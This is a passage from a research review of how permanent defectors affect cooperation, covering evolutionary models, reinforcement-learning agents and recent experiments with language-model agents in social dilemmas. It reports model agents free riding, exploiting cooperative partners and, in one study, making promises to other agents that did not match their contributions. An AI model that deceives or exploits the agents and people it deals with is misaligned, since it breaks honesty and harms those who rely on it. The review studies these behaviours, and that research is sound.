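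Committed cooperators and committed defectors also differ in how quickly they convert a population. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, point out that even one committed cooperator eventually leads a finite population to full cooperation, because chance will at some point make all the others cooperate and nothing can then reintroduce defection. But for a fixed share of committed cooperators, the wait grows exponentially with population size N when G is above y/w. Below that level, the number of updates per agent grows only logarithmically with N. Applying their formulas to committed defectors gives logarithmic growth for every G, since defectors have both the higher earnings and the committed support.

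Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 agents under stronger selection (β = 10). In the prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators had hardly any effect on the others, even when they made up as much as half of the population. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply if enough others cooperate, the rest of the population switched to full cooperation once about 15% were committed cooperators. Committed defectors could also tip a cooperative stag hunt into defection, and they would need exactly the same numbers as committed cooperators if the balance point between the two outcomes is at one half.

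When agents play only their neighbours, committed cooperators can even reduce cooperation. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, put bots with fixed behaviour among 100,000 agents on a grid. Without bots, clusters of cooperators survived when G and L were equal and below about 0.13. Bots that always cooperated broke up these clusters when agents copied strongly, because defectors next to a bot could exploit it forever and their high earnings attracted imitators. Bots that cooperated with 90% probability each round had the opposite effect, because they occasionally defected and earned a lot, and their neighbours then copied their mostly cooperative strategy.

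Si and colleagues also varied how often the bots cooperated. With G and L at 0.01, ordinary agents generally cooperated more alongside cooperative bots than alongside defecting ones. But *The Joker effect* (2011) describes a public goods model in which rare agents that only destroy, and gain nothing from it, set off bursts of cooperation. These agents differ from the usual permanent defectors because they damage defectors too.

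### Copying what is common

Agents may hesitate to do something that few others do, even if it would raise their payoff. *Social learning with complex contagion* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2024) combines this reluctance with payoff-based copying. An agent considers switching only if the other strategy is common enough among the agents it has just met. A strategy followed by a share y of agents passes this test with probability y^γ. When γ is 1, the model reduces to ordinary copying. When γ is 2, a strategy that 10% of agents follow passes only 1% of the time.

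In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, so G and L both equal c/(b − c). When γ is 2, cooperation spreads if its share is above

(1 + αc)/2

and dies out if its share is below that, where α is the strength of selection. With b at 5, c at 2 and α at 0.15, the dividing line is 65%. A population in which nearly everyone cooperates therefore stays that way. Defectors still earn more, but they are too rare for anyone to consider copying them. With γ at 1/2, agents are unusually willing to take up rare behaviour, and the population settles at a mixture with about 22% cooperating.

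This model also leaves out committed agents, and adding them creates a tipping point in each direction. With γ at 2 and the same payoffs, cooperation survives in a cooperating population as long as committed defectors make up less than about 11% of it. At 5%, more than 99% of the other agents keep cooperating. Converting a population that starts out defecting takes more than about 26% committed cooperators. If earnings didn't matter, both thresholds would be about 17%. Defectors therefore still have the advantage, but a small number of them does almost no harm, unlike under the other copying rules so far.

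### Leaving a defecting partner

In *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014), agents can respond to a partner only by leaving. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and has a rule for whether to stay after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. Agents without a partner form new pairs at random. When an agent dies, its replacement has a 5% chance of adopting a random strategy. Otherwise it copies a living agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff.

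In simulations with 400 agents and both G and L at 0.5, cooperation almost vanished when agents lived for 5 periods on average. When they lived for 50, cooperation became common whatever the starting point. The successful cooperators left any partner that defected and stayed with any that cooperated, so they ended up in long partnerships with one another. With an average life of 20 periods, the population could settle into either state, and in the cooperative one 68% of pairs cooperated. In theory, with a negligible number of random newcomers, 86% of pairs would cooperate in that state, even though about 39% of the agents looking for a partner would be defectors.

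Half of the random newcomers are defectors, who lower cooperation without ending it, much as a small committed minority does. The other half help a defecting population recover. When the share of random newcomers rises from 1% to 5%, the average life at which cooperation always takes over falls from 182 periods to 38.

Committed cooperators help here only if they leave defectors. In a run that began with cooperators who never left anyone, defectors who stayed to exploit them soon took over. Cooperation recovered after those cooperators died out and cooperators who left defectors replaced them.

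### Learning to defect from one's own rewards

Some agents change their behaviour without looking at anyone else's. In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023) model agents that compare their payoff with what they hoped to earn. They find that this favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than copying does. The most important case for artificial agents is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected.

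Suppose all the agents in a randomly matched group cooperate 80% of the time, with G at 1 and L at 0.5. Cooperation earns 0.7 on average and defection earns 1.6, so each agent learns to cooperate less. This lowers what the others earn, whether they cooperate or defect. By the time everyone cooperates only 20% of the time, cooperation earns −0.2 and defection 0.4, so everyone is worse off but defection still earns more. One of the simplest learning rules changes the probability p of cooperating in proportion to p(1 − p) times the payoff from cooperation minus the payoff from defection, which is the same form as the standard equation for copying.

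An agent with some memory could learn that cooperating now makes its partner cooperate later. Permanent defectors make this harder to learn, because they never respond and the agent loses L each time it cooperates with one. Chances to learn it also become rarer as other agents stop cooperating. If two agents each cooperate 5% of the time, independently, they both cooperate in one encounter out of 400 and in three consecutive encounters about once in 64 million sequences of three, so they have almost no experience of lasting cooperation to learn from.

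### Reputation among learning agents

Early work on reputation gave learning agents a lot of help. According to Song and colleagues, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) relied on some agents with fixed rules and added a reward based on how an agent would do against a copy of itself. A year earlier, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had proposed partner selection as another way to achieve cooperation.

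In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) let agents on a grid learn how to rate their neighbours. Cooperators earned less than defectors at first, then more as agents learned to give defectors low ratings. But the ratings changed the agents' rewards directly, so the agents learned from more than the prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

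Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed that help. Their method, COOPER, trains each agent to rate others and act on the ratings using only the rewards from the game, though it also encourages agents to agree with their neighbours' ratings. Ten agents met in random pairs for 50 steps, and each could give up 0.1 to give its partner 0.5. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, had no information about reputations and ended up defecting. COOPER agents learned to cooperate, even when they had to give up 0.3. They cooperated much less without gossip, and not at all without ratings based on their own encounters.

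In another test, Song and colleagues put one COOPER agent among nine agents that defected by default but cooperated with any partner whose reputation was above 0.5. Without it, the nine would have kept defecting. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its reputation passed the threshold, and then rated its partners well when they cooperated in return. Those ratings gave the nine a reason to cooperate with one another too. One learner could change the whole group only because the other agents were already set to cooperate with partners of good reputation. Permanent defectors would have ignored its reputation, and Song and colleagues did not test how many of those a group of COOPER agents could withstand.

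### Training with a mixture of partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate without reputations if their training partners are varied enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the same partner. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs, whose probability of cooperating was fixed for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the play what kind of partner they had.

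The learners ended up cooperating with each other under both training algorithms tested. When Weis and colleagues removed the programs, or told the learners which partner they were facing, the learners ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, in which a player makes cooperation its partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. An agent that faces many unknown partners learns to adapt during a game, which leaves it open to extortion. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthens that cooperation.

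The variety in the training pool matters, and permanent defectors would probably not provide it. Weis and colleagues drew each program's five probabilities of cooperating uniformly at random, so only about one program in 3,000 had all five below 20%. If half of an agent's games were against permanent defectors instead, it would learn only to defect from those games. The experiment also used fixed pairs, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would last when partners change every round.

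### When the partners change after training

An agent learns what works with its training partners, which may not work with others. Weis and colleagues trained one agent only against the fixed programs, and it became good at identifying each program and finding the best reply. They then stopped its training and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it. The first agent had never trained with a partner that adjusted to its behaviour, so its training gave it no incentive to resist one.

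Conventions can lead to defection even when no agent is trying to exploit another. When Song and colleagues' agents could all share ratings, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had just defected against. Well-known reputation rules mostly do the reverse. An agent trained on one of those rules would probably see these agents as unreliable and start defecting against them. The ratings might not help, because each agent learns its own scale, so a score of 0.7 can be good to one agent and poor to another.

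An agent trained among defectors may have learned to defect. If its developers stop its training and place it in a cooperative group, it can't learn that cooperating would now earn it more reward, so the group has in effect gained a permanent defector.

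## How language-model agents respond to defectors

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a language model in a written prompt and carries out the action the model chooses. The model is usually already trained, so the agent doesn't learn from rewards as the agents in the previous section did. It can still react to defection within a game because the prompt includes what its partners have done so far. Over longer periods, users may replace the model or its instructions with ones that earn more.

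Defection can spread by punishment only if agents react to it. Suppose being cheated lowers an agent's probability of cooperating by r, in its next encounter only. An agent with an r of 0 stops the spread but deters nobody. As with responses to a partner's record, deterring even a patient partner requires an r of at least G/(1 + L), or 2/3 when G is 1 and L is 0.5. If agents with an r of 2/3 reacted this way towards strangers too, each defection would lead to two more in total.

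### Reactions to cheating and to cooperation

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured this reaction in five small open models, using the same G and L. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions and answer without that step. Each model played 30-round games against simple programs. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and later cooperated only after the model had cooperated, and not always then. The generous programs cooperated in the first round, always returned cooperation and sometimes cooperated even after the model had defected.

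In another experiment, five copies of one model played each other in pairs, for ten rounds per pair, over many episodes. The agents saw the history of the current match and an anonymous record of earlier matches, so they couldn't recognise past partners. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to forgive, to retaliate only briefly, and not to exploit the final rounds. These "resilient cooperators" were modelled on the people Mao and colleagues had observed. The table gives all changes in percentage points.

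| Model | Drop in cooperation after a partner cheats | Change in unprompted agents when two cooperators join | Change in instructed cooperators when most others are unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 93 | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | 47 | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (reasoning) | 9 | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | 14 | −8.9 | −23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −28 | −11.5 | −5.7 |

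Only Qwen reacted strongly enough to pass the 2/3 threshold, although a weaker reaction could also deter cheating if it lasted longer. Llama was more likely to cooperate after its partner cheated it. These figures describe how agents treated the partner that cheated them, so they don't show whether the agents would also punish strangers, as contagion requires.

Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' reluctance to retaliate "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness. Against these particular programs, though, compliance would earn more than retaliation. An agent that always cooperated with the harsher extortionist would earn about 0.45 per round, while the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, which earns 0. But such compliance harms other agents, because it gives the extortionist no reason to stop.

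Among the reasoning models, those that reacted most to cheating also increased their cooperation most when cooperators were around. Conditional cooperators would behave this way, but the result doesn't prove that cooperation spread, because half of an unprompted agent's partners were now instructed to cooperate. Qwen's average cooperation could rise by 14 points if it cooperated 28 points more with those partners and treated everyone else as before.

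The unprompted agents also influenced the instructed cooperators, who in all five models cooperated less among unprompted agents than among their own kind. Their instructions allowed brief retaliation, so they were not unconditional cooperators. In Gemma's case, the unprompted majority wore down much of their cooperation. The experiment included no permanent defectors.

### Partners that never contribute

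Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, came closer to testing permanent defectors. In their game, six agents start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per agent, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

In one condition, an agent played with five scripted partners that never contributed. It could not reach the target alone, so its best choice was to contribute nothing. An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted might reasonably keep contributing for about six rounds. After that, the group would usually miss the target even if everybody contributed the maximum. The table shows the average number of units an agent contributed per game.

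| Model | With five copies of itself | With five that never contribute: target still possible | With five that never contribute: target out of reach | With five that always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 32.9 |

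Gemini kept contributing its usual share until the target was out of reach and then stopped, which looks more like giving up than like punishment. Claude and GPT cut their contributions sooner, but GPT gave even less to generous partners than to partners that gave nothing, so it was not simply returning what it received. Qwen gave more in total to partners that never contributed than to copies of itself. A group of agents like Qwen would not spread defection, but it would leave defectors better off.

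Huynh and colleagues varied both the risk of disaster and the fixed amount that a language model's partners contributed. For four models, the partners' contributions explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the model contributed, and risk explained almost none. When the models played with copies of themselves, four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero.

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that almost all agents in its experiment would compensate for others' greed. The 540 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro, drew on a shared store in groups of four, with each group made up of copies of one model. After eight periods, each agent stated how much it would take for every possible average taken by the others. In the basic version, between 92% and 100% of each model's agents would take less when others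 took more. No agent in any version planned to take the maximum regardless of what others took, whereas about 30% of people in a related game contribute nothing whatever others do.

We can conclude little from the absence of free riders, because the experiment contained no real dilemma. As Downes and colleagues acknowledge, agents always received what they asked for and the store could never run out, so no agent's withdrawals affected anyone else. Agents running the same model also received the same prompt within each version, which may explain some of the uniformity.

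In another version, agents had to take enough to keep a personal reserve above zero. Only 51% of the surviving Nova agents still compensated, while 27% would take more when others did, a reaction that could spread defection. So the type of agent that Downes and colleagues found may depend on the situation as well as the model.

### Random players on a network

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier human experiment with language-model agents in place of people. In the main setting, 625 agents each had four neighbours on a grid and chose one action per round towards all of them. The payoffs correspond to a G of 0.43 and an L of zero. Of nine open models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, cooperating 29% of the time against 37% for people.

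They then replaced some of the agents with players that cooperated or defected at random. These players cooperated half the time, more often than the language-model agents did, so they were not defectors.

When 40% of players acted randomly, the measure that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call "cooperation persistence" rose from 0.58 to 0.65. It is the share of rounds in which an agent repeats its previous action, so repeated defection counts too. Random players repeat themselves half the time, so the rate among the language-model agents must have risen from 58% to about 75%. Agents that chose independently each round would reach 75% by cooperating about 85% or about 15% of the time, so the measure can rise even when cooperation collapses.

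The effect also seems to depend on having the same neighbours. On the fixed grid, adding 20% random players raised persistence from 0.58 to 0.63. When the links changed every round, which is closer to random matching, the same share of random players lowered persistence from 0.61 to 0.59. The random players' own behaviour would account for that drop, even if the other players did not change. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

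A more robust result is that the agents were too much alike. On the fixed grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the language-model agents. This difference could affect how defection spreads, because some human victims may have slowed it by continuing to cooperate. If near-identical agents tend to retaliate, fewer of them will slow the spread this way, whereas if they tend to keep cooperating, defection is less likely to spread in the first place.

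### How much depends on the wording

A sentence or two in the prompt can change some of these reactions. Jung and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B often considered only the current round. It assumed a fixed chance that its partner would cooperate, worked out that defecting had a higher expected payoff whatever that chance was, and defected. This reasoning is correct for a single encounter but ignores how the partner will respond in later rounds. An agent that reasons this way can start defecting even if no partner has defected against it.

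After a reminder that the best choice in one round may not give the best total, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points, mostly because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous ones. The same reminder had little effect on Llama.

In their original prompt, Huynh and colleagues told agents that the group "must" reach the target but not what they personally wanted. Neutral wording made little difference in most cases. When the risk was zero, adding that only the agent's own final cash mattered cut Claude's contributions from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At positive risk, both still gave about 20. Removing two hints about an equal split nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's contributions, from 18 to 35. The tests with scripted partners all used the original prompt, so they don't show how agents with a clearly stated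 selfish goal would treat defectors.

The network experiment's prompt described the agents' neighbours as human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected behaviour. The same agents might treat one another differently if they knew their neighbours were also language-model agents.

### Reputation and gossip

Jung and colleagues also tested whether agents use a stranger's reputation. Each agent saw a stranger's score, between −5 and +5, and then played a single round with it. The score was the number of times the stranger had recently cooperated minus the number of times it had defected. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. Telling agents that their own choice would go on a public record raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and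 4 points in instruction-tuned models.

Heller and Mohlin's rational agents would not do this, because G was larger than L, which made it more tempting to cheat a partner with a good score. The one hint of that temptation was that reasoning models, when their choice was private, sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score than against those one point below.

A habit of rewarding good scores could help keep defectors out of a population, even when the payoffs would make records useless to rational agents. But the strangers in this test were invented, and no agent was affected by its own score. The test also used a form of image scoring, which lowers an agent's score even for defecting against a cheat.

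Zhu and colleagues study gossip among self-interested language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). According to Downes and colleagues, the study found that reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models did when cooperation depended on reputation. Downes and colleagues also cite Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games. They suggest that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. If they are right, reliable reputations would become more valuable as agents became more capable, because such agents would cooperate only when others could hold them to account.

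### Selfish instructions and selection

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, directly varied the share of uncooperative agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for 20-round group games and then turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one. The strategies could respond to how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, but the strategies themselves could not change during a game. Willis and colleagues then formed groups of 4 to 256 agents, each group using strategies from a single model, in every mixture of the two attitudes.

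In their public goods game, an agent could keep one unit or contribute it, and the group shared twice the total contributed. In groups of four, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT most closely matched a rule of cooperating if at least one of the other three had cooperated in the previous round. Groups built on these two models could therefore include many selfish agents, and their earnings collapsed only when the share of agents using collective strategies fell to around 40%. By contrast, Duffy and Ochs's typical conditional cooperator required most of the others to cooperate.

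Gemini's collective strategies came closer to requiring all three other agents to cooperate, which should make them fragile. Yet its groups did well even when every agent had selfish instructions, because its selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' did until the last round. Gemini did much worse in a game about harvesting a shared resource, where groups of 64 agents achieved only about half of the possible gains even when all had collective instructions.

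Willis and colleagues also simulated users copying one another. Each of 512 users chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy the choices of users whose agents had earned more, using the formula from the previous section. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with earnings scaled from the worst possible group total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Users choosing a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
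|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain no selfish agents and earn a lot. If half of all users choose a collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will be. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar result by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

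Group size also changed the incentives in the public goods game. A contributor got back half of its unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss from cooperating nearly doubled. The difference in results between the two sizes therefore doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. The results also varied with how strongly earnings influenced copying, but larger groups always had a higher risk of a bad outcome.

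Defection can take over in this way even if no agent retaliates, because users switch strategies. An agent that keeps cooperating with defectors does not prevent this, since its user sees that others are earning more. Users could change developer as well as attitude. In groups of 64, selfish GPT strategies came to make up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

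## Groups that mix models from different developers

Willis and colleagues built each of their groups from a single model. In a mixed group, the defectors may come from one developer's model, and the other models have to deal with them. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, where they put models from six developers together in groups of five.

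### Six models in groups of five

Each of the five agents in a group received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so an agent got back 0.32 tokens for each token it gave. An agent ended the round with 32 tokens if all five gave everything, and with 45.6 if it gave nothing while the other four gave everything. The agents were instructed to maximise their own earnings, and ordinary members saw only the group's total.

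Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token every round counts as cooperating 100% of the time. For this reason, the table also gives the average contribution in brackets. In these groups, all five agents ran the same model and there was no manager.

| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Public and private messages |
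|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 62% (5.7) |

The two experiments without messages used the same conditions, yet Gemini's results differ by about 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33. Seyedin and colleagues give no variance estimates, so these differences are the best available guide to how much their figures vary by chance.

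Neither Grok nor Qwen is a permanent defector in the theory's sense, although both look like one when they can't exchange messages. Exchanging messages made Grok a reliable contributor and got Qwen to contribute in most rounds, though about a fifth of Qwen's promises did not match what it gave.

Agents in all the mixed groups could talk to each other. Six of the groups each left out one model and had one agent from each of the others, and a seventh had four Claude agents and one Qwen agent. As a simple benchmark, the last column gives the average cooperation rate if each model had behaved as it did when talking to copies of itself.

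| Group without a manager | Cooperation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% | 98% |
| All except Gemini | 90% | 91% |
| All except DeepSeek | 86.5% | 90% |
| All except Grok | 85.5% | 91% |
| All except GPT-4o | 84% | 90% |
| All except Claude | 80.5% | 90% |
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 99.5% | 92% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group of five can keep one defector in check but not two. In the four groups that included both Qwen and Grok, those two agents drifted towards zero contribution by round 20. But the groups as a whole did not collapse. They cooperated 80.5% to 90% of the time, and their average contributions were within two tokens of the benchmark. There is little sign that the other three agents followed the defectors in cutting their contributions.

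The claim that one defector can be contained rests on the group of four Claude agents and Qwen. Each mix played only two games, or 200 decisions, and in this group only one decision was to contribute nothing. Qwen therefore contributed in at least 39 of its 40 rounds. But Qwen was also the only defector in the group without Grok, where 29 of the 200 decisions were to contribute nothing. If all 29 were Qwen's, it withheld its tokens in nearly three quarters of its rounds.

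The average contribution in that group was 17.1, so agents that gave anything gave nearly all 20 tokens. Qwen's partners therefore probably kept contributing in full while it exploited them, neither spreading the defection nor stopping it. Four identical cooperators may have more influence than four different ones, but two games are too few to tell.

### Managers and model names

In other groups, the agents elected a manager every five rounds. The manager saw each agent's contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the punished agent. An agent gained 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20 of its own, so a manager could cancel the gains of two agents that contributed nothing. The manager also had a similar budget for rewards.

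With an elected manager, all six mixes of five models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time, and Qwen gave an average of 19 tokens when grouped with four models that were more cooperative than it was. In every mix that contained Qwen, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points higher with a manager than without one. This fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's result that a public good can survive committed non-contributors if the group can penalise them, although their theorem concerns large populations.

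The manager did much less for groups of a single model. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it, but the managed groups could also talk, and talking alone raised Grok to 95%. Qwen reached 62% from talking alone and 56% to 76% with a manager. Four Qwen agents did better under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, at 91% to 95%, though these managers never punished or rewarded them. The possibility of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have responded to the manager's messages and example.

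Telling agents which model each of the others was running had no effect, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. The groups had an elected manager and already cooperated almost all the time, and agents could recognise each other by their fixed numbers. Ordinary members also couldn't see who had contributed what, so knowing which model another agent was running gave them nothing to act on.

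Other experiments suggest that what models are told about their partners can affect how they play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that Long and Teplica found that models changed their contributions to a repeated public good when told they were playing their own model. It also reports that in a game about undercutting a partner's price, the model Gemma cooperated only when told that its partner was 100% similar to it, and in that case it cooperated about 60% of the time.

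### When partners keep changing

Seyedin and colleagues kept each group together for the whole game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also matched a mix of models with new partners at random. They tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with G and L both equal to 1, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. The table gives the average gain over mutual defection as a share of the gain from full cooperation.

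| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single encounter | 7% |
| The same partners every round | 59% |
| New partners every round, with their recent history | 32% |
| New partners, with their past partners' histories too | 23% |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the last five arrangements can support full cooperation among rational agents who are patient enough. Their proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger and does not rule out equilibria in which everyone defects. The prisoner's dilemma they used is exactly on the boundary where Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation to fail when observers see both sides' past actions.

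Punishment explains only part of the poor result with changing partners. In two of the four games, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before any partner could have defected against it. In later rounds, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record.

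Gains were lower when agents had extra information about past partners, even though this information should help them tell justified defections from unjustified ones. The difference between 32% and 23% is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so it may be due to chance. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners change, "a few non-cooperative actors could suffice to poison the well". They used the same six models throughout, so their results don't show how the damage grows with the number of defectors.

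Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to models that earned more. When partners stayed the same every round, this raised the average gain from 59% to 99%. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, by contrast, copying successful users favoured selfish agents. The two results are compatible, because a selfish agent that keeps the same partner can gain by cooperating conditionally. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for changing partners, the case that matters most here.

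Contracts worked well partly because they change the payoffs. Suppose G and L are both 1, and two agents agree that a lone defector will pay its partner more than 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. A contract would also protect an agent from a permanent defector. If the defector refuses to sign, its partner can defect and lose nothing, and if it signs and then defects, it has to pay. The experiment enforced every contract automatically, but a real population would need an institution to do this.

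In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing partners, but most of the language models did not show this drop. Several kept cooperating, apparently by default.

### Which model is the defector

A developer's name does not reliably predict how its agents will behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds with the same partner. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

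GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. It cooperated in 2.1% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and 1.0% after its partner had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 was a conditional cooperator, at 92.8% and 4.5%, and so was Gemini 3 Flash, at 83.6% and 0.3%. If agents like Opus, after being cheated, reacted this strongly to the next stranger they met, but only that one, each defection would lead to seven or eight more in total. But Affonso's agents played fixed partners, so nobody knows whether they would react this way to strangers.

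Affonso finds that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does, yet cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Rates also changed quickly between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, and rising from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The most capable models, including Opus, played each game only once against each programmed opponent and never played other language models, so their individual rates are imprecise.

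An earlier experiment gives almost the opposite ranking of the two companies. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which 24 agents played one another in pairs and higher-earning strategies multiplied. Google's models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their scores. One tournament had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so δ was only 0.25, too low for grim trigger to deter cheating. A population that learned in 2025 to trust OpenAI's small models and distrust Google's would have been badly wrong about the next generation of models.

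None of the ten kinds of programmed strategy in the tournaments always defected, and Grok and Qwen changed their behavior once they could talk. The experiments with mixed models therefore provide little evidence about agents that nothing can persuade to cooperate.

### Defectors that arrive in blocks

Copies of one model may all defect for the same reason, such as a flaw in their training. This affects Sugaya and Wolitzky's anti-folk theorem, which depends on the number of permanent defectors being hard to predict. They don't discuss this case, so the calculations below are an inference from their theorem.

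Suppose 1,000 agents come from five developers, with 200 identical copies from each, and nobody knows which agent came from which developer. Each developer's copies are either all rational or all permanent defectors, so the number of defectors must be a multiple of 200. If Carol, a rational agent, is the only one to imitate a defector, the count becomes one more than a multiple of 200, such as 1 or 201, which could not otherwise occur. Δ, which measures how detectable her imitation is, therefore equals 1, and the theorem places no limit on cooperation.

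With a public screen showing how many agents defected each period, the rational agents could cooperate as long as the count was a multiple of 200. If G and L are both 1 and one developer's copies defect, a rational agent earns about 0.6 per period by cooperating, or 1.6 once by defecting, so a δ of about 0.63 is enough to deter defection. If two developers' copies defect, the required δ rises to about 0.83. If three do, cooperating earns less than mutual defection, and the remaining agents should stop cooperating.

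This escape can fail if each agent also has an independent chance of being a permanent defector, perhaps because of the prompt its user wrote. The count can then fall anywhere near a multiple of 200, and Carol can hide among the scattered defectors. The table assumes that each developer's whole block has a 5% chance of being defective.

| Independent chance that an agent always defects | Δ | Ceiling on cooperation by rational agents |
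|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | none |
| 1% | 0.13 | about 51% |
| 5% | 0.06 | about 24% |

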